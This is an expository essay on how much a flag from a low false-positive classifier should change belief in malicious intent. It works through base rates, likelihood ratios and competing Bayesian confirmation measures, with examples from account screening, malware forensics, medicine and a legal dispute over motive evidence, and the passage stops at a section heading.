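# How much a flag from a low false-positive classifier should change belief in malicious intent

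## What a flag is and the numbers that describe it

A classifier is a program that sorts cases, such as messages, accounts or people, into classes. Spam filters are classifiers, and so is the browser software that blocks fake login pages. Many classifiers have just two classes, harmful and harmless, and a *flag* is the output of such a classifier when it labels a case harmful. Banks run classifiers on payments, antivirus companies run them on files, and companies that offer AI models run them on conversations to find users who want help with fraud, hacking or weapons. In most of these settings, nearly everyone whose activity the classifier checks is doing nothing wrong.

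When a disease is rare, a medical test can give the right result for almost every healthy person and still produce mostly false alarms, because there are so many healthy people. Someone who interprets a positive result without considering how rare the disease is commits the *base-rate fallacy*. The same problem arises with flags when malicious intent is rare. How much a flag should change anyone's belief that an account holder means harm depends on a few simple fractions, which are easiest to learn by counting.

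### Ten million accounts

Suppose a service has 10,000,000 accounts, and 100 of them belong to people with a malicious purpose. The other 9,999,900 are *benign*. Suppose also that somebody knows which accounts are which, though in practice nobody does. The service runs a classifier over every account. It flags 80 of the 100 malicious accounts and misses 20. It also wrongly flags one in ten thousand benign accounts, or about 1,000.

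| | Malicious | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 80 | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| No flag | 20 | 9,998,900 | 9,998,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are malicious. Here it is 100 in 10,000,000, or 0.001%. Medical writers call it the prevalence or, for a single patient, the pretest probability. An article for eye doctors, *Likelihood ratios*, puts the prevalence of one common form of glaucoma at about 2.5% among South Indians over 40. A South Indian over 40 who walks into a general eye clinic therefore has about a 2.5% chance of having the disease before the doctor asks any questions. Likewise, an account the service knows nothing else about has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being malicious.

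The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of malicious cases that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. It is also called sensitivity or recall. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of benign cases that the classifier flags, here 1,000 of 9,999,900, or 0.01%. Medical papers usually give the specificity instead, which is 100% minus the FPR.

The *positive predictive value* (PPV), which engineers call precision, is the share of flagged cases that are malicious. The classifier flagged 1,080 accounts and 80 of those were malicious, so the PPV is 7.4%. The *flag rate*, the share of all cases that the classifier flags, is 1,080 in 10,000,000, or about 0.011%.

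In the example, about 93 of every 100 flags are wrong, even though the FPR is only 0.01%. The FPR is the fraction of benign accounts that are flagged (the table's second column), while the share of wrong flags is the fraction of flagged accounts that are benign (the top row). Specialists can confuse the two as well. Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) write in *PhreshPhish*, a dataset for training detectors of phishing websites (fake sites that steal passwords), that a detector should rarely if ever block a legitimate site, and they take this to imply high precision. It implies high precision only if phishing is common enough. The benchmarks they built have base rates between 0.05% and 5%. At 0.05%, 100,000 sites would include 50 phishing sites. A detector that caught all 50 and wrongly blocked only one in a thousand legitimate sites would block about 100 legitimate ones, so about two thirds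 of its blocks would be mistakes.

Overall accuracy doesn't help either. The account classifier is wrong about 1,020 accounts in ten million, which makes it 99.99% accurate. A program that never flagged any account would be more accurate, at 99.999%, because it would be wrong about only the 100 malicious ones. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (Bulgakov and Turchin, 2026) makes the same point with a base rate of 1%, at which a program can score 99% accuracy without detecting any cases.

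### From counts to odds

*Odds* compare the number of malicious accounts with the number of other accounts, whereas a probability compares it with the total. The *prior odds* that an account is malicious, before any flag, are 100 to 9,999,900, or 1 to 99,999. The *posterior odds*, among the flagged accounts, are 80 to 1,000, or 1 to 12.5.

To get from one pair of numbers to the other, follow what the classifier did to each group. Of the 100 malicious accounts it kept 80%. Of the 9,999,900 benign accounts it kept 0.01%. So

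80 / 1,000 = (100 × 0.8) / (9,999,900 × 0.0001)

and the right-hand side splits into two factors:

(100 / 9,999,900) × (0.8 / 0.0001).

The factor on the left is the prior odds. The factor on the right is the TPR divided by the FPR, and its name is the *likelihood ratio* (LR). It expresses how many times more probable a flag is if the account is malicious than if it is benign. Here it is 0.8 divided by 0.0001, or 8,000. Nothing in the argument depended on these particular counts, so the rule holds for any classifier:

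posterior odds = prior odds × LR.

This is Bayes' theorem in its odds form. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves. The posterior odds of 0.08 become 0.08 / 1.08, which is the same 7.4% that came from counting. Bulgakov and Turchin give an equivalent formula that goes straight to the probability. With *p* for the base rate, it reads

PPV = (*p* × TPR) / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR).

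The numerator is the share of all accounts that are malicious and flagged, and the denominator is that share plus the share that are benign and flagged.

In the theorem, the base rate affects only the prior odds, and the classifier's performance affects only the LR. If the service had 10,000 malicious accounts instead of 100, the same classifier would flag 8,000 of them along with the same thousand or so benign accounts. The LR would still be 8,000, but the PPV would rise from 7.4% to 89%.

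scikit-learn's *Class Likelihood Ratios to measure classification performance*, a worked example from the documentation of a free machine-learning library, shows the same thing on artificial data. Its developers trained a model on a population in which half the people had a disease, then applied it unchanged to populations in which between 20% and 90% did. The LR hardly moved, going from 4.5 to 4.2. The PPV that those figures imply climbs from 54% to 97%. This is why a researcher can measure an LR on a convenient test set, with plenty of malicious cases in it, and carry the result over to a population where malice is rare. The transfer works only if the malicious and benign cases in the test set resemble those in the population. The developers made sure of that by generating all their data with the same process, and a real service has no such guarantee.

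The LR also has no finite value when a test contains no false positives, because the FPR is then zero. If the classifier has some true positives, the LR is a positive number divided by zero, which is usually written as infinity. If it flags nobody in either group, the LR is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, and scikit-learn's developers warn against reading it as infinite.

### A measured case

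The account example is invented. Measured numbers are available in *When "Benign" Is Unverified* (Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues, 2026), which examined public datasets from memory forensics, the study of a computer's working memory for traces of an intruder. One dataset holds 3,468 samples, of which 2,502 are labeled "malware" and 966 "benign". Each sample has a set of yes-or-no indicators. The researchers asked what would happen if an analyst treated a single indicator as a verdict.

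An indicator for network connections was set on 1,381 of the malware samples (55.2%) and on 30 of the benign ones (3.1%), which gives an LR of 17.8. Of the 1,411 samples that carry the flag, 98% are malware, but that figure depends on malware making up 72% of the dataset, and few computers are that likely to be infected. Chudasama and colleagues therefore projected the result to a population in which 1% of machines are infected. The precision there is 0.15, so about 17 flags in 20 would fall on clean machines. They calculate that at this base rate a flag needs an LR above 99 to be more likely right than wrong.

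A second indicator, for code that one program has injected into another, was set on every malware sample but also on 53.4% of the benign samples. Its TPR is therefore 100%, but its LR is only 1.87, and at a base rate of 1% only one in 54 of its flags would be correct. The connection flag misses almost half of the malware but is much stronger evidence, because it is so much rarer on benign machines. For a flag on a rare harm, most of the strength has to come from a low FPR. The TPR cannot exceed 100%, so a classifier that already catches 80% of malicious cases can raise its LR by at most a quarter by catching more of them, while cutting the FPR to a tenth multiplies the LR by ten.

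These figures need some caution because nobody had independently checked that the "benign" samples came from clean machines. If some of the 30 flagged ones came from infected machines, the measured FPR is too high and the connection flag is better than it looks. Some of the 936 benign samples without the flag could also have come from infected machines, in which case the flag misses more malware than the 55.2% suggests.

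A small mistake in the same paper shows why odds and probabilities should be kept separate. One of the researchers' own models had an LR of 1.41, and they write that its verdict makes infection 1.41 times more probable than before. The verdict actually multiplies the odds by 1.41. In the data they used to test that model, 61% of the cases were labelled as malware and the precision was 69%, so the probability rose by a factor of only 1.13. The mistake is harmless when the probabilities before and after are both small, because the two factors are then nearly equal.

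### Right about the odds, wrong nine times in ten

The flag on an account multiplies the odds of malice by 8,000, yet more than nine in ten flagged accounts are not malicious. Both figures describe the same classifier, although they sound like they describe two different ones.

They are answers to different questions. One question is how much the flag moved the person who saw it, and the other is what that person should now believe. The statistician Richard Royall drew a distinction of this kind in 1997, and Shetty, Brittan and Bandyopadhyay (2024), in *Empirical Bayes Methods, Evidentialism, and the Inferential Roles They Play*, take it up. Given a positive test, one can ask what to believe, how strong the evidence is for one hypothesis as against another, and what to do. Their illustration is a chest X-ray for tuberculosis. The X-ray is positive for 73.33% of people with the disease and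 for 2.85% of people without it, which makes the LR 25.7. By a common convention that they mention, a ratio of 8 or more is already fairly strong evidence. Yet a survey from 1987 found only 9.3 cases per 100,000 people, and at that base rate just 239 of every 100,000 positive X-rays come from a person with tuberculosis. (The paper also prints the resulting probability as 0.00293. Its own count shows that 0.00239 is correct.)

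*Diagnostic testing in psychiatry* gives another medical example, with rounder numbers. In a hypothetical population of 100,000 people, a disease affects one in a thousand, and a test for it has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. A hundred people have the disease, and 99 of them test positive. Of the 99,900 healthy people, 999 also test positive. The LR is 99, and a patient with a positive result has a 9% chance of being ill.

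| Flag or test | Base rate | LR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray (Shetty and colleagues) | 0.0093% | 25.7 | 0.24% |
| Imaginary disease (*Diagnostic testing in psychiatry*) | 0.1% | 99 | 9.0% |
| Network connections (Chudasama and colleagues) | 1%, assumed | 17.8 | 15% |
| Account flag | 0.001% | 8,000 | 7.4% |

The account flag has by far the largest LR in the table, some 450 times that of the network-connection flag. Acting on it would still be wrong more often, because the odds before the flag are much lower. Raising odds of 1 to 99,999 to even takes an LR of 99,999, about 12.5 times the account flag's 8,000. With the TPR held at 80%, the classifier could reach even odds only by cutting its false flags from 1,000 to about 80, or one for every 125,000 benign accounts.

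So a flag can be strong evidence even when its PPV is low. Here it raises the probability that an account is malicious from one in 100,000 to about one in 13.5, and a reviewer who checks the 1,080 flagged accounts will find 80 of the 100 malicious ones without opening the other ten million. But even when the LR is huge, the person behind a flagged account may be unlikely to mean harm.

How to measure the change in belief is still an open question. The same flag multiplies the odds by 8,000 and raises the probability by 7.4 percentage points, and the second figure makes it look weak. Philosophers have proposed several such formulas, called confirmation measures, but disagree about which of them measures evidential strength.

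## Choosing a measure of support: likelihood ratio, probability difference and others

Confirmation theory is the part of philosophy that studies how evidence supports hypotheses. Most people who work on it today are Bayesians, who hold that evidence confirms a hypothesis if it makes it more probable and disconfirms it if it makes it less probable. They therefore agree that a flag confirms malice whenever the TPR is higher than the FPR, but they disagree about how to measure the amount of support. *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support* (Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez, 2007) lists eight formulas from the literature and proposes a ninth, and no two of the nine rank all cases in the same order.

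### Five formulas

Eells and Fitelson (2000), in *Measuring Confirmation and Evidence*, call the *probability difference* the most standard measure of support. It is the PPV minus the base rate, or how many percentage points the flag adds to the probability of malice. The *probability ratio* is the PPV divided by the base rate.

The *log likelihood ratio*, also known as the weight of evidence, is the logarithm of the LR. Taking the logarithm preserves every ranking, gives an uninformative flag a weight of zero, and allows the weights of independent flags to be added.

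The philosophers David Christensen and James Joyce compared cases with the evidence to cases without it. For flags, the *Christensen-Joyce difference* is the share of flagged cases that are malicious (the PPV) minus the share of unflagged cases that are malicious.

*Measure Z* is the rise in the probability of malice after a flag, divided by the largest rise possible from the base rate. If a flag raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the rise is 40 points out of a possible 80, so Z is 0.5. If evidence lowers the probability, Z is negative, and its size is the drop divided by the base rate.

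The TPR, the FPR and the base rate *p* are enough to compute all five. In the earlier formula, the PPV is *p* × TPR divided by the flag rate. Dividing the PPV by *p* gives

probability ratio = TPR / flag rate.

Subtracting *p* from the PPV instead leaves *p* × (TPR − flag rate) / flag rate. The flag rate is an average of the TPR and the FPR with weights *p* and 1 − *p*, so TPR − flag rate equals (1 − *p*) × (TPR − FPR). Therefore

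probability difference = *p*(1 − *p*)(TPR − FPR) / flag rate.

Z is this difference divided by 1 − *p*:

Z = *p*(TPR − FPR) / flag rate.

The Christensen-Joyce difference, as Steel (2007), in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory and the Likelihood Principle*, points out, is the probability difference divided by the share of cases without the evidence:

Christensen-Joyce difference = probability difference / (1 − flag rate).

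Only the log likelihood ratio, log(TPR / FPR), does not depend on *p*. Here are the results at three base rates for the account classifier, which has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 0.01%.

| | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 7.4% | 88.9% | 99.9% |
| LR | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Log LR (base 10) | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Probability ratio | 7,407 | 889 | 10 |
| Probability difference | 0.074 | 0.888 | 0.899 |
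| Christensen-Joyce difference | 0.074 | 0.889 | 0.977 |
| Z | 0.074 | 0.889 | 0.999 |

From left to right, the probability ratio falls sharply while Z rises almost to its maximum. The probability difference also rises over these three columns, but for this classifier it peaks at a base rate of about 1.1%, where a flag raises the probability of malice from 1.1% to 98.9%. (The peak is at 1 / (1 + √LR).) The difference shrinks toward zero if malice is much rarer, because the flag then leaves malice improbable, and also if nearly everyone is malicious, because the probability then has little room to rise.

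At 1 in 100,000 the probability ratio is close to the LR, as it always is when the probabilities before and after the flag are both small. The exact relation is

probability ratio = LR × (1 − PPV) / (1 − *p*).

The correction factor, (1 − PPV) / (1 − *p*), is close to one when both probabilities are small. Here it is 0.926, which reduces the LR of 8,000 to a ratio of 7,407. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000 it is 0.111. The LR has no upper limit, but the ratio of PPV to *p* cannot exceed 1 / *p* because the PPV cannot exceed 100%. If one account in ten is malicious, no evidence can have a ratio above 10.

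### One population, one ranking

Much of this variation disappears if the hypothesis and the population stay the same. With *p* fixed, the probability difference, the probability ratio, the LR and Z depend only on the PPV, and all rise with it. So if a service runs two classifiers for the same kind of malice on the same accounts, all four measures rank the same classifier's flags as stronger evidence.

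The Christensen-Joyce difference can disagree, because it also depends on how many accounts the classifier flags. Suppose one account in ten is malicious, and a new classifier catches only 10% of the malicious accounts but never flags a benign one, so every account it flags is malicious. Its Christensen-Joyce difference is 0.909, lower than the 0.977 of the old classifier, which flags some benign accounts. This is because the new classifier leaves more malicious accounts among the unflagged.

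Steel thinks results like this disqualify the Christensen-Joyce difference. He argues that two pieces of evidence support a hypothesis equally if they would each bring it to the same probability, because a Bayesian would then make the same decisions after learning either one. A Bayesian chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and that calculation uses only the hypothesis's final probability. In one of Steel's examples, a hypothesis starts at 60% and either of two observations raises it to 80%, but the Christensen-Joyce difference is 0.27 for one and 0.40 for the other.

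The argument assumes that the person is practically certain of the evidence. If they doubt that the observation occurred, the probability of the hypothesis if it did not occur matters too. This is rarely a problem with flags, since logs record whether the classifier flagged an account. According to Steel, Joyce accepts that the measure fails as an account of what one learns from evidence, but keeps it to describe how far a present belief depends on evidence already accepted. For a flag on a rare harm, the choice makes almost no difference, because the flag rate is so low that dividing by 1 − flag rate barely changes the result.

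### Two populations, two rankings

The other four measures diverge when the base rates differ, as they do between the flag on the large service, where one account in 100,000 is malicious, and a flag on a small forum, where one in ten is. The forum's classifier is crude, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%.

| | Large service | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| PPV | 7.4% | 50% |
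| LR | 8,000 | 9 |
| Probability ratio | 7,407 | 5 |
| Probability difference | 0.074 | 0.400 |
| Christensen-Joyce difference | 0.074 | 0.488 |
| Z | 0.074 | 0.444 |

The large service has by far the stronger flag by the LR and the probability ratio, but the forum has the stronger flag by the other three measures. People can accept every number in the table and still disagree about which row measures support, so more data would not resolve which flag is stronger. A dispute between the psychologists Davis and Follette and their critics over evidence of rare crimes depended on the same choice of measure.

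The LR and the probability ratio can also rank classifiers differently. If the account classifier runs where one account in ten is malicious, its probability ratio is 10. A weaker classifier, with an LR of 20, has a probability ratio of 19.6 where one account in 1,000 is malicious.

In *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation*, Fitelson (1999) surveyed well-known arguments in confirmation theory and found that many depend on an unstated premise that some measures of support are appropriate and others are not. Such arguments may fail under a different measure, a problem he called *measure sensitivity*.

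One of these arguments concerns hypotheses with irrelevant additions, such as the hypothesis that an account holder is malicious and was born on a Tuesday. Birthdays don't affect the classifier, so a flag is just as probable if this hypothesis is true as it is if the holder is malicious. Most Bayesians want to say that the flag still supports the longer hypothesis less. Support for the longer hypothesis is one-seventh as large when measured by the probability difference, and slightly smaller when measured by the LR, which falls from 8,000 to about 7,490. Support is the same for both hypotheses when measured by the probability ratio, at 7,407.

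Steel defends the ratio for cases where the hypotheses exclude one another and all have the same form, as when an archaeologist compares possible dates for the abandonment of a site. None of these hypotheses is just another one with an irrelevant claim added, so the objection can't arise. Steel notes that most applied Bayesian statistics is like this. The ratio is therefore usable in such cases, but this defense doesn't help anyone who wants one measure for every case.

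### When a flag is proof

The measures differ most when the evidence proves the hypothesis. A flag proves malicious intent only if the FPR is exactly zero, which real classifiers can at best approach. With an FPR of zero, the PPV is 100%, the LR is infinite and Z is 1, whatever the base rate. The probability difference is 1 − *p*, which is 0.99999, 0.999 and 0.9 at the three base rates in the earlier table. The probability ratio is 1 / *p*, which is 100,000, 1,000 and 10 at the same base rates.

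The likelihood ratio and the probability difference also behave differently when the PPV is already close to 100%. Where one account in ten is malicious, the account classifier has a PPV of 99.89%. Cutting its FPR by a factor of 100 would multiply the LR by 100, to 800,000, but would raise the PPV only to 99.999% and the probability difference only from 0.899 to 0.900.

Fitelson, and Crupi and colleagues, think support should be at its maximum whenever the evidence proves the hypothesis. They see confirmation theory as an extension of deductive logic, and in deductive logic nothing supports a conclusion better than premises that entail it, however probable the conclusion was beforehand. Fitelson calls this requirement *Logicality*.

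Crupi and colleagues use a die to show that the probability difference breaks a closely related rule, that proof must always count for more than inconclusive evidence. Learning that a fair die came up 2 proves that it did not come up 1, and raises the probability of "not 1" from 5/6 to 1, a difference of 1/6. Learning only that it came up 1 or 2 raises the probability of "1" from 1/6 to 1/2, a difference of 1/3, so the inconclusive evidence scores higher. It also has the higher probability ratio, 3 against 1.2. The LR and Z are both higher for the proof, with an LR of infinity against 5 and a Z of 1 against 0.4.

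Other philosophers want nearly the opposite. Brössel's *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux* discusses Franz Huber's *Continuity* requirement. Huber wants confirmation to guide people to theories that are both true and informative, and he counts a hypothesis as more informative the less probable it was initially. If the evidence leaves two hypotheses almost equally probable, Continuity requires more support for the one that was initially less probable. The probability difference and the probability ratio meet this requirement, but the LR and Z do not.

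Brössel proves that no formula can satisfy both Logicality and Continuity. Suppose we have proof that an account on the large service is malicious, and equally good proof against an account in a population where 99% of accounts are malicious. Logicality requires the maximum support in both cases, so the support must be equal. The final probabilities are also equal, so Continuity requires more support in the case where malice was rare. Both requirements have some appeal, because the two proofs are equally conclusive, but we learn very little from the second when almost every account in that population is malicious.

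He tests nine measures against six requirements, drawn from four arguments that Bayesians value. The log likelihood ratio fails only Continuity, and the probability difference fails only Logicality. Z fails Continuity and, of the three requirements about irrelevant additions, the one for evidence that counts against the hypothesis. The log probability ratio fails four of the six requirements.

### The argument for the likelihood ratio

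José Zalabardo argued in 2009 that the likelihood ratio is the right measure. In *A New argument for the Likelihood Ratio Measure of Confirmation*, Glass and McCartney (2015) set out his argument and try to repair one of its steps.

Zalabardo begins with an example from George Schlesinger that compares two cases. In the first, a type of aircraft seems to have a one in a billion chance of crashing on any flight, until an inspection finds a flaw that makes the chance one in a hundred. In the second, soldiers about to land behind enemy lines by glider learn that bad weather has raised their risk of dying from 26% to 27%. Schlesinger and Zalabardo both judge the inspection result to be much stronger evidence of a crash than the weather is of death. Yet the probability difference is almost identical in the two cases, and slightly larger for the gliders. The probability ratio is ten million for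 the aircraft and 1.04 for the gliders, and the likelihood ratio is close to it in each case. Zalabardo concludes that the probability difference is the wrong measure.

The example depends on its numbers, though. Roche, in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and partial discrimination*, keeps the aircraft case unchanged but has the weather raise a soldier's risk from 1% to 99%. The weather report now seems the stronger evidence. The probability difference is also larger for the weather report, at 0.98 against 0.01. But the probability ratio is still higher for the aircraft, at ten million against 99, and so is the likelihood ratio, at about ten million against 9,801. Flags on rare harms resemble the aircraft case, because the flag makes malice vastly more probable but still improbable. People's intuitions evidently depend on which cases are compared, so neither example can settle which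 measure to use.

Zalabardo uses medical symptoms to choose between the LR and the probability ratio. If wheezing and a dry cough are equally common among people with asthma, but wheezing is rarer among people without it, then wheezing is better evidence of asthma. All the main measures agree on this, since there is a single hypothesis with a fixed base rate. Zalabardo then extends the rule to different hypotheses. He holds that if weight loss is as common in lung cancer as wheezing is in asthma, but has a higher FPR, then wheezing supports asthma more than weight loss supports lung cancer. This extended rule always holds for the LR but sometimes fails for the probability ratio.

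Roche doubts the extended rule. Suppose two tests both have a TPR of 100%, but the first has an FPR of 0.0005% and the second 0.001%. The first is used for a condition that 99% of people have, and the second for a condition that about 5% have. A positive result on either test makes its condition practically certain. The LR is 200,000 for the common condition and 100,000 for the rare one. But the positive result raises the probability of the common condition by less than one percentage point, and that of the rare condition by about 95, so it is hard to insist that the first result must be the stronger support.

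Glass and McCartney have a similar worry. They compare two cases with a TPR of 95%. In the first, the FPR is 1/40 and the hypothesis has a prior of 2/3. In the second, the FPR is 1/30 and the prior is 1/10. The LR is higher in the first case (38 against 28.5), and Zalabardo's extended rule also ranks support higher there. But the probability ratio is higher in the second case (7.6 against 1.48), and the aircraft example was persuasive because it involved a large relative increase.

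Glass and McCartney therefore replace the extended rule with a weaker one that applies only to a single piece of evidence. Suppose a flag has the same TPR for fraud and hacking but is rarer among people who aren't committing fraud than among people who aren't hacking. Under the weaker rule, the flag must support fraud more than hacking. The probability ratio breaks even this rule, because it equals the TPR divided by the flag rate, which are both the same for the two hypotheses. They still use the aircraft example to exclude the probability difference. They exclude the Christensen-Joyce difference because it can assign less support to the piece of evidence that leaves a hypothesis more probable. Of the measures they consider, only the LR remains.

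In *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure*, Roche replies to writers who describe support as how far the evidence makes the hypothesis more probable. Roche finds four ways to make that exact. One can start from the base rate or from the probability in unflagged cases, and measure either the absolute distance to the new probability or the share of the way to certainty. From the base rate, the absolute distance is the probability difference and the share is Z. From the unflagged cases, the absolute distance is the Christensen-Joyce difference and the share is a version of Z. The likelihood ratio matches none of the four. When the evidence proves the hypothesis, the ratio is infinite whether the hypothesis began at 1% or 99%, although the absolute distances are 99 points and one point.

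For the share of the way to certainty, Roche constructs a series of cases in which the LR grows without limit while the final probability falls toward zero. The same can happen with flags if each new version of a classifier has a hundredth of the previous FPR and the same 80% TPR, but is used on a population where malice is a thousand times rarer than in the last.

| Base rate | FPR | LR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
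| 1 in 100 thousand | 1 in 10 thousand | 8,000 | 7.4% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 800,000 | 0.79% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 100 million | 80,000,000 | 0.08% |

In the last row, the LR is enormous, but the flag has moved the probability less than a thousandth of the way to certainty. I think Roche's objection refutes the claim that the LR measures how much a hypothesis's probability has changed. The LR may still measure something else.

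All of these arguments use measures only to rank cases. Vassend (2014), in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, also wants equal intervals on the scale to represent equal amounts of support, just as equal intervals on a thermometer represent equal changes in temperature. He argues that only the log likelihood ratio can provide such a scale. Anyone who needs to add up support has a reason to want one, but it isn't needed to judge which of two flags is stronger.

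### The argument for Z

Crupi and colleagues reach Z by repairing other measures. They take seven that break their rule about proof, among them the probability difference, the probability ratio and the Christensen-Joyce difference. They divide each by the value it has when the evidence proves the hypothesis, so that proof always scores 1. The probability difference is 1 − *p* for a proof, and dividing by that gives Z directly. For the ratio they first subtract 1, so that worthless evidence scores zero. A proof then scores (1 − *p*) / *p*, and

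(PPV / *p* − 1) × *p* / (1 − *p*) = (PPV − *p*) / (1 − *p*),

which is Z again. All seven measures turn into the same formula. This is a striking result, though it will move only those who already think that every proof deserves the same score.

Their second argument also comes from logic. A jack must be a face card, but a face card need not be a jack, so support need not be equal in both directions. Refutation is equal in both directions. For example, no card is both an ace and a face card, so each refutes the other equally. Crupi and colleagues want the same symmetry when evidence counts against a hypothesis without refuting it. They imagine one machine that detects aces and another that detects face cards, each right 95% of the time. "The first machine reports an ace" should then count against "the second machine reports a face card" exactly as much as the other way round. Of the measures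 they examine, only Z and its close variants have all the symmetries they ask for.

If the machines err independently, Z is −0.47 in both directions, while the LR is 0.46 in one direction and 0.50 in the other, so the LR breaks the symmetry only slightly. Glass and McCartney reply that the LR has the symmetry in the extreme case, where one statement refutes the other, and that this may be all an extension of logic requires. They also raise the aircraft example against Z, where Z is 0.0100 for the aircraft and 0.0135 for the gliders.

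### What people's judgments follow

Psychologists have asked which measure best matches people's judgments. This requires distinguishing support from final probability. In an example from Mangiarulo, Pighin and colleagues (2021), learning that a figure is a circle raises the probability that it is black from one in three to 50% and lowers the probability that it is white to 50%. This evidence supports black and counts against white, even though both are now equally likely.

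Tentori, Crupi, Bonini and Osherson ran the main experiment, in *Comparison of confirmation measures* (2007). For each of 26 participants, they secretly picked one of two urns at random. Urn A held 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. The participant watched ten balls being drawn one at a time, without replacement, and after each draw judged how much it affected the hypothesis that the urn was A and the hypothesis that it was B. The researchers calculated each measure's value for every draw and correlated these values with each participant's ten judgments.

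Crupi and colleagues later added Z and several other measures to the comparison. The table gives the average correlations. The LR appears as (LR − 1) / (LR + 1), which ranks cases in the same order as the LR but runs from −1 to 1.

| Measure | Urn A | Urn B |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.756 | 0.775 |
| LR, rescaled | 0.740 | 0.754 |
| TPR minus FPR | 0.730 | 0.745 |
| Probability ratio minus 1 | 0.619 | 0.557 |
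| Christensen-Joyce difference | 0.594 | 0.613 |
| Probability difference | 0.573 | 0.589 |
| Final probability | 0.488 | 0.508 |

Z did best, and it predicted better than the rescaled LR for 18 of the 26 people on each hypothesis. But the gap between the two was not statistically significant for urn A and only borderline for urn B. The design makes them hard to separate because Z and the rescaled LR are equal when a hypothesis starts at 50%. They therefore match on the first draw and diverge only as later draws move the odds.

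The participants also never judged anything like a flag on a rare harm. The two urns were equally likely at first, and a first black ball only doubled the odds of urn A. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how people would judge an LR of 8,000 at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, where Z is 0.074 and the rescaled LR is 0.9998.

Later work also casts doubt on whether any formula of this kind could fit people's judgments completely. *Determinants of confirmation* (Tentori, Crupi and Osherson, 2007) found that people's judgments of support sometimes depend on more than the probabilities of the evidence and the hypothesis. Their follow-up, *Second-order probability affects hypothesis confirmation*, reports evidence against the weaker idea that the probabilities are enough as long as the subject matter stays the same. Even a formula that fit perfectly would describe how people weigh evidence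 without showing that they weigh it well.

### More than one kind of support

Several of these philosophers doubt that there is a single right measure. Roche suggests that the LR measures how well evidence discriminates between a hypothesis and its negation. Suppose you build a test for one disease and a friend builds one for another. Both tests detect every case, but yours has an FPR of 1 in 20 and your friend's 1 in 10. Yours is the better test, even if your disease is so common that a positive result hardly changes anyone's mind. Zalabardo's extended rule is quite sensible as a rule about discrimination, though it looked doubtful as a rule about increases in probability.

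Steel defends what he calls restricted pluralism, the view that different measures suit different purposes, but his argument from decisions excludes any measure that can assign different support to two pieces of evidence that lead to the same probability. The probability difference, the probability ratio, the LR and Z all meet this requirement. Because his argument compares evidence for one hypothesis with a fixed starting probability, it cannot be used to decide between the large service and the forum.

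Brössel finds pluralism attractive but thinks its defenders still need to show that each measure they keep does something important that the others don't, and to give a principle for discarding the rest. This is hard to do for scientific reasoning in general but easier for flags, because people use flags for a few definite purposes.

The LR is the only one of the five measures that doesn't change with the base rate, so it is the one engineers need for comparing classifiers tested on different populations. The probability ratio is useful for planning reviews. On the large service, a reviewer who opens flagged accounts will find 7,407 times as many malicious ones as a reviewer who opens the same number at random. The probability difference expresses the same gain in absolute terms, as 7.4 more malicious accounts for every hundred opened.

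Z is harder to justify as a separate measure. When malice is rare, subtracting the base rate and dividing by one minus the base rate both change almost nothing, so Z nearly equals the PPV, the probability that a flagged person is malicious. The probability difference also nearly equals the PPV. Reporting either measure alone therefore leaves out how much lower that probability was before the flag.

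## A dispute over evidence of rare crimes

In April 2002 the journal *Law and Human Behavior* published an article by two psychologists who argued that evidence of a motive for murder is often nearly worthless. In 2003 the journal printed two critical replies, with an introduction and a rejoinder. The dispute was over evidence about husbands on trial for killing their wives, such as evidence that a husband had affairs or had beaten his wife. Such evidence works much like a flag, because only some husbands have the trait and the harm it is supposed to reveal is very rare.

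In law, the *probative value* of evidence is how much it helps to prove a disputed fact. A judge may keep evidence from a jury if its probative value is small compared with the prejudice it could cause, so a formula for probative value can affect what jurors hear.

### What Davis and Follette measured

Davis and Follette (2002), in *Rethinking the Probative Value of Evidence*, objected to what they called intuitive profiling, in which people infer a crime from a trait they associate with it, such as embezzlement from an employee's debt. Their main example was the unfaithful husband. They calculated the greatest probative value that infidelity could have, using assumptions about how often unfaithful and faithful husbands commit murder and how long marriages last. By this calculation, an unfaithful husband was less than one tenth of one percent more likely than a faithful one to kill his wife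 at some point in the marriage. They also found that anyone who inferred murder from infidelity would be wrong more than 99% of the time. They concluded that the probative value of such evidence does not outweigh its potential to prejudice a jury.

"One tenth of one percent more likely" is a difference in percentage points, although it sounds as if infidelity multiplies the risk by 1.001. Davis and Follette call it an absolute difference measure in their rejoinder, *Toward an Empirical Approach to Evidentiary Ruling* (2003). It compares unfaithful husbands with faithful ones, not with husbands in general, so it is the Christensen-Joyce difference from the previous section. For a trait that a quarter of husbands have, it is a third larger than the probability difference.

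Invented figures show how the maximum can be so low. Suppose that one husband in 5,000 kills his wife, and that one in four is unfaithful. The difference is largest if every killer was unfaithful. In that case, a group of 5,000 husbands contains 1,250 unfaithful ones, of whom one (0.08%) kills his wife and 1,249 do not, and 3,750 faithful ones, none of whom do. The absolute difference in the probability of murder is therefore 0.08 percentage points.

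In this example only unfaithful husbands commit murder, which is the closest connection a trait this common could have with the crime. The score is still less than a tenth of a point, because it can't exceed the murder rate divided by the share of husbands who have the trait. If 30% of killers were unfaithful, hardly more than the 25% among other husbands, the score would be about 0.005 points. Both results are "less than one tenth of one percent", so we can't tell from a score in that range whether infidelity has much to do with murder or almost nothing.

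The 99% figure in Davis and Follette's analysis of false positives is the share of positive results that are false, or 100% minus the positive predictive value (PPV). It is not the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of actual negatives that test positive, which is only about 25% in the example.

### The reply from the likelihood ratio

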